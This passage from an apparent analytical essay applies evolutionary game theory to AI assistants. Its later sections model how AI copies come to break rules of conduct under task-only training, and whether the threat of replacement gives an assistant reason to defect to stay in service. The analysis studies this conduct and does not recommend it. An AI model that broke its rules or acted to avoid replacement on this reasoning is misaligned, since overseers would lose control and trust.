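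The more damaging sequence involves agents that always cooperate. As long as they score the same as the reciprocators, their share of the population drifts by chance, and selection does not correct it. A constant defector that enters this population earns 14 points from each reciprocator but 50 from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, the defector's average exceeds the others' 30, and defectors spread.

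As defectors spread, they leave themselves fewer agents to exploit. Unconditional cooperators score nothing against a defector and disappear first. Reciprocators, which play tit for tat, score 9 points against each defector and decline more slowly. If they still make up more than one in 17 agents when the last unconditional cooperator is gone, they recover. In a population of 100, eight reciprocators are enough for that recovery. If fewer are left, defection takes over and lasts until chance and mutation bring reciprocators back above the threshold.

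Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modeled a finite population with mutation and found that it cycled from constant defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to constant defection. The population could spend virtually all its time, on average, playing tit for tat. The classical theory of infinite populations would predict that constant defection wins, because it was the only strategy that does strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) found regular cycles in a deterministic model, a version of the replicator equation where some agents mutate and tit for tat gets a slightly lower payoff for being more complex than its rivals.

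The assistants on the shared service could go through the same sequence. While the service runs smoothly, an assistant that would push back against greedy neighbours gets the same results as one that would put up with anything. Users who compare results therefore have no reason to prefer the first kind, and it may become rare without anyone noticing until aggressive assistants arrive and the results differ.

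A more complex strategy, missing from a model with only three or four, might escape the cycle. García and van Veelen tested this by simulating strategies as finite automata, machines that move between a finite number of internal states according to what their partner does. Mutations could add or delete states, with no cap on the total. In populations of up to 1,024 agents, with δ = 0.75 and every agent defecting at the start, cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly.

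Most of the changes took the indirect route, in which a strategy that earns the same as the current one spreads by drift and allows in another that could not have entered alone. García and van Veelen report that this route accounted for over 80% of transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Defection is displaced the same way. Suspicious tit for tat is indistinguishable from constant defection as long as everyone defects, so it can drift in. Once suspicious tit for tat makes up about a tenth of the population (at δ = 0.9), a strategy that cooperates for two rounds and then copies its partner earns more than the defectors, because suspicious tit for tat copies its first cooperative move and the two cooperate from the second round on.

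García and van Veelen conclude that cooperation will keep collapsing however smart the strategies are, which supports the part of premise 4 about understanding. But universal defection doesn't last either, and that counts just as much against the part about defectors spreading. The theorem behind the simulations establishes only that there is a way out of every equilibrium. They argue that how much of the time a population spends cooperating depends mainly on which new variants appear and how often. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) supports this argument with its finding that a higher mutation rate, which keeps the population diverse, led to more cooperation.

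Some strategies do resist invasion for longer. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) ran Moran processes for every pair drawn from 164 strategies, some of which they had trained by simulated evolution. The strategies that best resisted invasion had developed a handshake, a distinctive series of opening moves by which copies recognise one another. An ordinary unconditional cooperator doesn't play the handshake, so it can't spread by drift, but a variant that plays the handshake and then cooperates unconditionally still could. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff.

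*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes another candidate, CAPRI, a strategy that bases each move on the last three rounds. The paper reports that CAPRI is evolutionarily robust for every population size and every ratio of benefit to cost. Robustness is weaker than stability, because it means only that selection doesn't favour any rival's takeover. A rival that earns the same payoff can still take over by chance.

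### Mistakes and forgiveness

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a follow-up to Boyd and Lorberbaum's paper, shows that a strategy without a random element can be stable after all if agents sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Every situation then comes up sooner or later, so strategies that tie without mistakes no longer do. To be stable, such a strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible history, including those that only a mistake could produce.

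Constant defection meets that condition, but tit for tat doesn't. When two agents play tit for tat at δ = 0.9 and one defects by accident, the other expects 26.3 points from then on if it retaliates, as the rule requires, and 30 if it ignores the slip.

Imhof and colleagues (2007) worked out which strategies a Moran process with rare mutations and occasional errors selects in a large population when pairs play infinitely many rounds. In their simplified payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. The strategies selected changed with each new strategy they allowed.

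A population with only constant defection and tit for tat ends up playing tit for tat, but defectors take over when unconditional cooperation is added. Errors set off retaliation between two tit-for-tat agents, which lowers their average to 2.25 points a round in the standard game. An agent that always cooperates ends the retaliation at once and averages nearly 3 points against tit-for-tat agents. Selection therefore favors unconditional cooperators, which would otherwise depend on drift to spread, and defectors spread after them.

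Another simple strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, avoids both weaknesses. It repeats its last move if that move earned a high payoff (5 or 3) and switches if it earned a low one (1 or 0). When one of two such agents defects by mistake, it gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. Unconditional cooperators can't drift into a population of these agents, because an agent that defects against one of them by mistake earns 5 and keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Nature*, reported that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful in simulations with many strategies that choose their moves partly at random.

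Win-stay, lose-shift gives a constant defector another chance every second round, so it beats constant defection only when cooperation is valuable enough. Imhof and colleagues found that the benefit must be more than three times the cost, or more than twice the cost when tit for tat is also present. Tit for tat never wins in their four-strategy model, but it displaces the defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift then replaces it. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift fails to resist constant defection even with tit for tat's help. A constant defector among win-stay, lose-shift agents collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a total of about 31 points, one more than those agents earn from each other.

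Generous tit for tat, which cooperates with some fixed probability even after a defection, does better where the benefit is small. The table gives the share of time a population of 10,000 agents spends on the leading strategies, as Imhof and colleagues calculated it. The four strategies described above are always available, and the last two columns add a generous one.

| Benefit divided by cost | No generous strategy | It forgives 1 defection in 10 | It forgives 1 in 3 |
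|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | Constant defection 97% | Generous 63%, constant defection 36% | Constant defection 95% |
| **2** | Constant defection 92% | Generous 67%, constant defection 30% | Generous 49%, constant defection 46% |
| **2.5** | Win-stay, lose-shift 97% | Win-stay, lose-shift 94% | Win-stay, lose-shift 93% |
| **3** | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% | Win-stay, lose-shift 100% |

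In the table, at a ratio of 1.5, a little forgiveness makes a population of defectors mostly cooperative, but too much leads it back to defection. In models of this kind, adding one strategy can change whether selection appears to reward defection, even at the same ratio, so the conclusion depends on which strategies the modeller includes. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing them, the first of which is that the strategies should be unbiased and equally demanding to compute.

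### Extortion and generosity

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a simple strategy can force a partner to accept an unfair share of the gains from cooperation. Theorists had assumed for decades that this was impossible. Such a strategy, called an extortioner, cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. The following extortioner works for the standard payoffs in an endless game.

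| Last round (extortioner's payoff, partner's payoff) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Its payoff above 1, minus twice the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (3, 3) | 8/9 | −1/9 | −2 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated (0, 5) | 1/2 | −1/2 | −9 |
| Only the partner cooperated (5, 0) | 1/3 | +1/3 | +6 |
| Both defected (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, a cooperative move counts as a chance of 1 and a defection as a chance of 0. Each number in the last column is 18 times the number beside it. Over a long game, the rises and falls in the extortioner's chance of cooperating must cancel out, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column therefore averages zero too, whatever the partner does, so the extortioner's gain over the 1 point of mutual defection is exactly twice its partner's.

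The partner can still improve its own score, but only by improving the extortioner's twice as much. Its best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 2.25 points a round and the extortioner 3.5. Press and Dyson point out that an agent which only adjusts towards higher scores will end up cooperating in this way. An agent that understands the extortioner's strategy can instead refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, which turns the game into a bargain over how to divide the gains.

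Extortioners would take over if selection rewarded outscoring the partner in each pairing. But when two extortioners meet, each demands twice the other's gain above 1 point, the score two constant defectors each get. Both demands can be met only if neither gains anything, so each earns 1 point. An unconditional cooperator in a population of extortioners earns 2.25 points and spreads. If these are the only two strategies, extortioners settle at two-sevenths of the population. Extortioners can't spread where everyone plays tit for tat, because tit for tat's long-run score always equals its partner's, and an extortioner and its partner can score equally only if both earn 1 point.

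In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that when such strategies evolve, selection disproportionately favours generous ones, the mirror image of extortion. A generous agent accepts more than its share of any shortfall from full cooperation. For example, it can ensure that whenever the two agents average less than 3 points, its own shortfall is twice its partner's. It therefore never outscores its partner, and against a constant defector it averages about 0.8 points while the defector gets 1.9. But generous agents earn 3 points from one another, so a constant defector can't invade a population of them. By the replicator equation, they displace constant defectors once they exceed one-sixth of the population. Stewart and Plotkin also found that in some conditions generous strategies outperform even win-stay,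 lose-shift.

Extortion may still help start cooperation. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, modelled populations that change in small steps. In large populations, extortioners appeared only briefly, but they helped move the population from selfish strategies to strategies that never outscore their partner. Those strategies are vulnerable in turn, and the population cycles here as well.

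Extortion failed against human partners for the reason that Press and Dyson's remark about understanding would suggest. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous co-players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even though refusing reduced their own earnings.

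## Selection on the goals of agents that reason for themselves

The models of selection described so far copy strategies between agents that don't reason. Premise 4's claim that defectors spread "whatever the agents understand" is easy to grant for such agents, because they understand nothing. But a user who copies a neighbour's AI assistant copies a model and an instruction, not a list of moves, and the assistant must work out from its aims what to do in each situation. Selection then acts on those aims and affects the assistant's conduct only through its reasoning. An agent that understands the value of cooperation might therefore reason its way to conduct that earns more than defection does.

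Economists study such agents with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes the approach as working on two timescales. In the short run, the agents' goals stay fixed, and they settle into an equilibrium in which each does as well as it can by its own goals. In the long run, the mix of goals changes because agents whose choices earn more points leave more copies.

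### Visible goals

Suppose some agents in the single-round dilemma want points but value an outcome 3 points less if they defect against one of their own kind. Call these agents loyal, and those that want only points selfish. When two loyal agents meet and recognise each other, cooperating is the dominant choice for both. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2 (5 − 3); if the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting −2 (1 − 3). A loyal agent defects against a selfish one.

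Let *x* be the share of loyal agents, and suppose agents meet at random and can see each other's goals. A loyal agent earns 3 points from each loyal partner and 1 from each selfish one, for an average of 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. A selfish agent earns only 1 from any partner, because every partner defects against it. Loyal agents therefore spread from any starting share, whereas tit for tat at δ = 0.9 had to start with about 6% of the population. Loyal agents also don't need a second round to punish anyone.

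Premise 4 fails in this population because the outcome depends on what the agents understand about one another. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* separates two effects of having an unselfish goal. The direct effect is that the agent gives up points. The indirect effect is that others who can see the goal treat the agent differently, which can more than make up for the loss.

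Not every unselfish goal survives selection when other agents can see it, though. The generous assistant, for example, values its partner's points exactly as much as its own, so it cooperates even with selfish agents that can see its goal. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models agents whose goals determine both whom they pair up with and how they play, and finds that selfish goals and goals that aim at efficiency can each fail to prevail.

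Agents can also fake visible goals. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that results of this type are vulnerable to mimics, which signal a preference for cooperation and then defect on cooperators. In a population of almost all loyal agents, each earns 3 points, and a selfish agent that passes for loyal earns 5. If loyal agents see through the disguise with probability *q* and then defect, the mimic averages 5 − 4*q*. They keep it out only if they detect it more than half the time, or if the disguise lowers its payoff enough to cancel its lead. A language model loses almost nothing by writing that it values cooperation, so its word is poor evidence of its goals unless other agents can check it, for instance by reading its code. In the paper's model, the abilities to deceive and to detect evolve along with the preferences, so selection also shapes how visible goals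 are.

### Hidden goals

If the agents can't see one another's goals, a loyal agent must treat every partner alike. Suppose first that it always cooperates, because it would rather be exploited by strangers than betray one of its own. Loyal agents then earn the same as cooperators that don't reason, an average of 3*x* points against 1 + 4*x* for selfish agents, and die out just as surely.

The milder loyal agents count a betrayal as a loss of 3 points. If the other loyal agents are cooperating, such an agent gains 1 + *x* points on average by defecting on a stranger, but the risk of betraying another loyal agent costs it 3*x* in expectation. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only while at least half the population is loyal. As the loyal share falls from a half towards a third, the agents cooperate less and less often, and at a third they stop. They then earn exactly what selfish agents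 earn, so selection no longer removes them. The population ends up with everyone defecting, though about a third of its members still want to cooperate with their own kind.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that when agents see each other's goals, a stable outcome must be efficient. When goals are hidden and agents meet at random, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game as scored in points, and in the single-round prisoner's dilemma the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) shows that when goals are hidden, the strategies that are evolutionarily stable among agents that follow a fixed programme are exactly the ones that rational agents play in equilibrium once selection has shaped their goals. Premise 4 therefore has its best support where goals are hidden, because selection there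 leads both kinds of agent to behave the same way.

That support is fragile, because Dekel and his co-authors also found that an inefficient outcome that is stable when goals are completely hidden can become unstable if agents have any chance, however small, of seeing each other's goals. Suppose that each agent independently sees its partner's goals 10% of the time, and that a few loyal agents enter a selfish population and cooperate only when they see that their partner is also loyal. When two loyal agents meet, both see this 1% of the time and get 3 points each. Exactly one sees it 18% of the time, and they average 2.5 each. Otherwise both get 1. Loyal agents therefore average 1.29 points when they meet each other, while every other pairing gives each agent 1 point, so the loyal agents spread. However, a 10% chance of detection is far too low to keep out mimics.

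### Agents that ask "what if everyone did this?"

Alger and Weibull still assume that agents can't see each other's goals, but drop the assumption that they meet at random. Their index of assortativity, σ, is how much more likely an agent is to meet a given type if it belongs to that type than if it doesn't, in the limit where newcomers are rare. It is 0 when agents meet at random and one-half when siblings interact.

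A type can meet itself often without any assortment. If 60% of AI assistants run one model and all assistants meet at random, copies of that model meet each other 60% of the time, but other assistants also meet it 60% of the time, so σ is 0. If copies of the model instead met each other 72% of the time and other assistants met it 42% of the time, σ would be 0.3.

The agents that selection favours in this setting have an unusual goal. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the points an agent gets by playing *x* against *y*. Alger and Weibull's agent, which they call *homo moralis*, maximises

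(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is what the agent earns. The second is what it would earn if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act.

In a simpler dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by a larger amount *b*. Cooperating instead of defecting changes the first term by −*c*(1 − κ), whatever the partner does, and the second by κ(*b* − *c*). The sum is κ*b* − *c*, so the agent cooperates when κ exceeds *c*/*b*. If *b* is three times *c*, the agent needs a degree of morality above one-third. It cooperates because it cares about the answer to the hypothetical question, not because it believes its partner will copy it. Whether another agent would have reason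 to adopt that goal is a separate question.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that selection favours a κ equal to σ, and the dilemma just described shows why. Cooperators earn *b* − *c* each. A rare defector among them meets another defector with probability σ and a cooperator otherwise, so it averages (1 − σ)*b*. The cooperators do better when σ exceeds *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, they earn 2 points, while the defector earns 1.8 if σ is 0.4 and 2.4 if σ is 0.2. A moral agent with κ = σ thus already plays the strategy that would earn a rare newcomer the most, so the newcomer cannot beat it.

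When agents meet at random (σ = 0), selection produces purely selfish agents, as *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) stresses. When σ is positive, selfish goals are unstable wherever they lead to different behaviour from the moral goal that selection favours. In this dilemma the behaviour differs only when σ exceeds *c*/*b*, so positive assortment below that threshold changes the selected goal without producing cooperation.

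*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) defines this goal for groups as the payoff an agent would expect if each of the other members independently switched to the agent's strategy with probability κ. In the public goods game with a pot that doubles, such an agent contributes when κ exceeds one-third in a group of four and about 49% in a group of 64. The required κ never rises above one-half, even though a contributor's own return keeps shrinking as the group grows. Group size therefore affects this agent much less than it would affect a selfish agent that had some reason to contribute. However, selection produces a κ that high only if the members of a group resemble each other to that degree.

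### Objections to the moral type

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem. Two partners each choose how much effort to make, and the larger effort counts for more in their joint output. With σ at one-half, the supposedly stable moral agent makes an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A newcomer that picks at random between 1.45 and 1.55 earns about 3.7512 and can invade. Akdeniz and colleagues call this failure relatively minor, and restricting which newcomers are permitted repairs it.

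Their other, more fundamental objection is that the theorem assumes agents settle on equilibria in which both do the same thing and neither randomises. Without those restrictions, the moral type can become unstable. If agents can randomise, any stable type behaves like an ordinary altruist, which adds σ times its partner's payoff to its own. When a task needs only one hard worker, two altruists can divide the roles, which is difficult for agents that judge each option by what would happen if both chose it.

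This dispute matters less for the prisoner's dilemma. In the version with a fixed cost and benefit, an altruist also cooperates when its weight on the other exceeds *c*/*b*. With the standard payoffs, and agents that may randomise independently, both types always defect if their weight is below one-quarter and always cooperate if it is above two-thirds. In between, both cooperate in equilibrium with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), where κ is the weight for either type. At a weight of one-half, that probability is two-thirds.

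It is doubtful that the theory explains human morality. Akdeniz and colleagues judge the evidence across species to be mixed at best. Humans don't live among genetic relatives more than other species do, and their morality extends to unrelated people, although culture can bring similar people together in ways that genes do not. Humans are also unusually good at working out what others want, which fits poorly with a theory that relies on hidden goals. Alger and Weibull note that their model doesn't allow for mimicry or for choosing one's partners.

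### When one verdict falls on every copy

In all these models, the agents that earn most on average leave the most copies. This may not hold when many copies of one agent share the same luck. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers a lineage, a population of copies of one agent, such as all the running instances of a model. In each generation, every copy chooses whether to complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards the same one of these two actions for every copy. Only the copies that took that action reproduce.

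Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But a lineage whose copies all reason this way dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average. If the copies divide 80/20 between the two actions, each succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the lineage grows faster in the long run than under any other division.

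To see why, let *f* be the share of copies that choose the task, and *m* the number of new copies that each successful one leaves. The lineage grows by a factor of *mf* when the environment rewards the task and *m*(1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm,

0.8 log(*mf*) + 0.2 log(*m*(1 − *f*)),

which is highest at *f* = 0.8. If *m* is 2, the 80/20 lineage grows by about 21% a generation in the long run, a 90/10 lineage by 16%, and an evenly split one not at all.

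What a copy earns here doesn't depend on what the other copies do, so this isn't a social dilemma. It bears on premise 4 because it shows that the behavior most likely to get an agent copied can differ from the behavior that selection makes common. Suppose that in four months out of five, users keep the assistants that push for as much capacity as they can get, and in the fifth the shared service cuts off every assistant that pushed. Pushing gives each assistant its best chance of being kept, but a lineage of assistants that always push won't last. A lineage can last if its assistants sometimes hold back, even though doing so lowers each one's own chance of being kept.

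The 80/20 result assumes that all copies face the same verdict and that violators of the rule leave no copies. If each copy's user decided independently, always choosing the task would also be best for the lineage. If all copies face the same verdict only half the time, the lineage does best when its copies choose the task 88% of the time. If violators keep a tenth of the copies they would otherwise leave, the best share is 89%, and if they keep a fifth or more, the lineage does best to ignore the rule. The model also treats the lineage as infinitely large. In a lineage of ten copies that each follow the 80/20 mix, there is about an 11% chance in any generation that all ten choose the task.

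### How learned conduct wears away

A lineage rarely has advance information about how often the environment will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues have it learn from past cases. In each kind of situation, its copies choose a task with a probability close to the fraction of past cases in which that task earned the reward. Selection can change a population's average behaviour by the same formula without any learning, if the population contains many lineages, each with a fixed mix of tasks, and the starting mixes follow a suitable distribution.

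Learning by counting has an advantage over goals with fixed weights. The loyal agents' 3-point penalty is such a weight, and a large enough reward for defecting overrides it. If defecting on a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, a loyal agent would betray its own kind, since it would still get 4 points after the penalty, compared with 3 for cooperating. Brennan and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that weigh task against conduct by a fixed formula and choose partly at random. As the value of the task rises, such an agent becomes almost certain to choose it, even where people never reward that choice. An agent that counts rewards considers only how often the task earned one, so the size of the stakes doesn't affect its choice.

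However, later rewards can undo what an agent learned from earlier ones. Suppose that a lineage has met some situation 100 times, and that people never reward the task there. The lineage starts out as if it had already seen one result of each kind, so about 1% of its copies (1 in 102) now break the rule. Its developer then trains it in a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. After *n* such cases, the share that breaks the rule is (1 + *n*)/(102 + *n*), which reaches one-half at *n* = 100, the same number of cases it took to form the habit.

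The first violation comes much sooner because every case adds another chance of one, starting near 1% and rising by almost a percentage point with each case. If an evaluator checks one decision each time, at least one violation becomes more likely than not after 12 cases. The table gives the numbers for other amounts of learning, and for an agent that forgets by moving 10% of the way towards each new result.

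| Memory | Earlier cases that rewarded conduct | Task-only cases until at least half the copies break the rule | Task-only cases until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts every case** | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Counts every case** | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| **Counts every case** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| **Forgets gradually** | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| **Forgets gradually** | No limit | 7 | 5 |

If an agent never forgets, a hundred times more learning delays the reversal a hundredfold but the first violation only about ninefold, because the time until the first violation grows roughly with the square root of the agent's experience. When many copies are in use, that time also shrinks with the square root of their number. An agent that forgets keeps behaving well only while something keeps rewarding it for doing so.

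Brennan and colleagues saw the same contrast in small neural networks, which they trained first on simulated human judgments, with about 139 cases of each situation, and then on task completion alone. A network that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and that kept retraining on its whole history, broke rules 12% of the time after 21 task-only cases per situation. A network that learned only from the newest case broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four. Networks that learned by repeating their own successful actions moved towards always taking the action more likely to be rewarded, rather than matching the reward frequencies. That is best for a single copy, but in the model it wipes out the lineage. These networks had only the two stakes of a situation as inputs, and nobody has yet shown that language models follow the same pattern.

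More capable agents may converge faster on the wrong target. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends the lineage model to agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, these agents adapt faster than a population that relies on selection alone, which can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. But if the agents evaluate variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only makes them converge on it faster, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

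A developer could instead build in an absolute prohibition that later training cannot weaken. In the model, this is the best choice when people never reward the forbidden action. If they reward it even 5% of the time, every copy refuses when people want the action, and the lineage ends after an average of 20 situations where the prohibition applies.

Violations appear so quickly partly because of the harsh assumption that an agent that refuses a rewarded task leaves no copies. If it instead keeps half of its copies, a lineage does best by never breaking the rule, as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. An agent that has learned from 100 cases and aims at that optimum then commits no violations during the first 100 task-only cases.

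## Whether the threat of being replaced makes defection rational

Premise 5 is that an agent that must persist to achieve its aims does best by defecting. Selection can make defectors common without giving any particular agent a reason to defect. A man who donates to a sperm bank may leave more descendants than his neighbours, but that gives him a reason to donate only if he wants descendants. Similarly, if users copy assistants that defect, that gives an assistant a reason to defect only if staying in service helps it get something it wants.

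The usual reply, which premise 5 borrows from Omohundro and Bostrom, is that continuing to exist helps an agent achieve almost any aim. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich treat this as a separate argument from the one about selection, since it would apply even to an AI that nobody had selected. Premise 5 combines the two, since the threat of replacement comes from selection and the reason to avoid it comes from the agent's own aims.

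But an agent that cares about outcomes should compare what it would achieve if it stayed with what its successor would achieve. The assistant that wants only to get its user's job finished by noon still gets what it wants if the user replaces it at eleven with another that will also finish by noon. Users tend to switch to assistants that earn more for them, so an assistant that wants only good results for its user will often have reason to welcome its successor.

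The generous assistant, which counts its partner's points equally with its own, has more to lose, because its successor would probably be a defector. Against a cooperator, it produces 6 points a round by its own count if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. A selfish successor would also produce 5. So if the assistant has to defect in every round to keep its place, it achieves no more than the successor would, and it does better to cooperate until its user removes it. The same is true against a defector.

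Defecting helps the generous assistant only if it can stop later. Suppose its user tries it out for ten rounds, keeps it if it scores well enough, and then ignores scores for the next hundred rounds. If its partners cooperate, it loses 10 points, by its own count, from defecting during the trial and gains 100 afterwards. If users never stop comparing scores, the assistant can never safely stop defecting.

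It also matters what persists. If a developer retrains an assistant until it is selfish and keeps it in service, the assistant survives in name, but nothing continues to pursue its old aims.

### How the risk of removal changes the calculation

An agent that wants points for itself, and can't collect any after its removal, loses by being replaced. Selection then affects its choice through δ, the chance of another round. Suppose its user removes it after each round with some fixed probability, regardless of what it did. Its effective δ is the original δ multiplied by the probability that it stays. With δ = 0.9 and a partner that plays Grim, cooperating remains worthwhile until the risk of removal exceeds about 44% a round, when the effective δ falls below 0.5.

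Turnover among partners has the same effect, because a new partner that doesn't know about an earlier defection won't punish it. If users replace each of two assistants with a 30% probability after every round, the effective δ is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.44, which is low enough that each assistant does better by defecting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the repeated game becomes more like a single round as δ approaches zero. People have used this to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers, and why diners tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

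Premise 5 needs the more specific claim that cooperating itself raises the risk. Suppose the user removes the assistant only after rounds in which it cooperated. Against Grim, defecting throughout is still worth 14 points, since defecting carries no extra risk. Cooperating throughout is worth 15.8 points if the risk from cooperating is 10% a round, but only 10.7 if it is 20%. Defection becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 13%. At that point the effective δ for a cooperator is still 0.79, well above the usual threshold of 0.5, so that threshold is too low when cooperating itself endangers the agent.

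However, users might be just as likely to remove the defector. After first defecting against Grim, the defector earns 1 point a round, while assistants in cooperating pairs earn 3. If its user drops it after the first 1-point round, defecting is worth 5 + δ in total, and the δ needed for cooperation falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. The threat of replacement then makes cooperation slightly easier to sustain.

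### Competing with a single rival

The result is different if survival depends on outscoring one particular rival. Suppose a company runs two assistants side by side, lets them deal with each other for a month, and keeps whichever scores more. Each assistant's survival then depends on its lead over the other. The lead stays the same if both cooperate or both defect. It rises by 5 if the assistant defects on a cooperator and falls by 5 if it cooperates with a defector. Defecting therefore leaves the assistant's lead 5 points higher than cooperating would, whatever the rival does.

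This is a zero-sum game, because one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Mutual cooperation is no better for either agent than mutual defection, so cooperation is no longer useful as a means to a higher payoff. Playing more rounds doesn't change this. Each agent can guarantee a lead of at least zero by always defecting, and no outcome gives both of them more than that, so there is no mutual gain for the folk theorem to support. Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any of its partners, so it could at best draw this contest.

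Most competition lies between these extremes. Suppose an agent wants to maximise its lead over the average of its rivals, and its partner is only one of them. If there are *n* agents in all, each point the partner gains takes *w* = 1/(*n* − 1) of a point off the agent's lead. With a partner that plays Grim, cooperating is worthwhile when δ is at least (2 + 3*w*)/(4 + *w*).

| Number of competing agents | What a partner's point costs the agent | δ needed for cooperation |
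|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | None below 1 is enough |
| **3** | 1/2 | 0.78 |
| **4** | 1/3 | 0.69 |
| **11** | 1/10 | 0.56 |
| **101** | 1/100 | 0.51 |

With a hundred rivals, the agent has almost as much reason to cooperate as one that cares only about its own total. Two cooperating agents give each other points that the other 99 don't get, so both gain relative to the rest.

A head-to-head trial for a single contract and an election between two parties that also have to work together both resemble the first row. A large market in which users choose among many assistants is closer to the last row, as long as no assistant deals mainly with its closest competitor. If users drop an assistant only when its own results fall below a fixed standard, its partner's score doesn't count against it, and only the effective δ matters.

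### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

None of this gives an assistant a reason to cooperate if it cares only about its own points and will be gone after the current exchange. David Gauthier thought such an agent could still have one. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option that is best for it at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it expects to do the same, even if it could gain by defecting, and defects against the rest.

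In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sets out the argument in two steps. It is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because this brings an agent the highest utility it can practically get from dealing with other constrained maximisers. Once an agent has become one, it is rational to act as one. The benefit comes from access to partners, since, as *Contractualist Moral Cognition* explains, straightforward maximisers are excluded over time from some opportunities to cooperate. Hobbes also warned the Foole about exclusion, but Gauthier's agent keeps an agreement even when it knows that a breach would go unpunished.

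When agents are transparent, meaning that everyone can see their dispositions, others cooperate only with an agent they can see is constrained. This defeats the obvious argument against the first step, which is that a straightforward maximiser earns at least as much as a constrained one whatever the others do, so it seems better to be straightforward. That argument treats the others' conduct as fixed. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel describes how Gauthier sets it against his own argument, applying both to transparent agents.

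Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and gets exploited. In every other case both agents defect and get 1 point.

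A constrained maximiser gains 2 points over that baseline when it cooperates with another and loses 1 when it is exploited, so it averages 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 points whenever it exploits someone and averages 1 + 4*rq*. It is better to be constrained when

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + 1/(2*r*).

If almost everyone else is constrained, mutual recognition must be more than twice as likely as exploitation. If half are, it must be more than 2.5 times as likely, and if only a tenth are, more than 6.5 times. The formula applies to a single encounter, so no one can be punished in a later round.

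Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added accidental exploitation to this model. For example, one constrained maximiser may recognise another and cooperate, while the other fails to recognise it and defects. With the standard payoffs, this helps Gauthier's argument, because the two average 2.5 points instead of the 1 point each would get if both defected. Suppose each constrained maximiser recognises its own kind 80% of the time, independently of the other, and half the population is constrained. If we count only mutual recognition, being constrained is better as long as *q* is below about 26%. If we also count accidental exploitation, the limit rises to about 35%.

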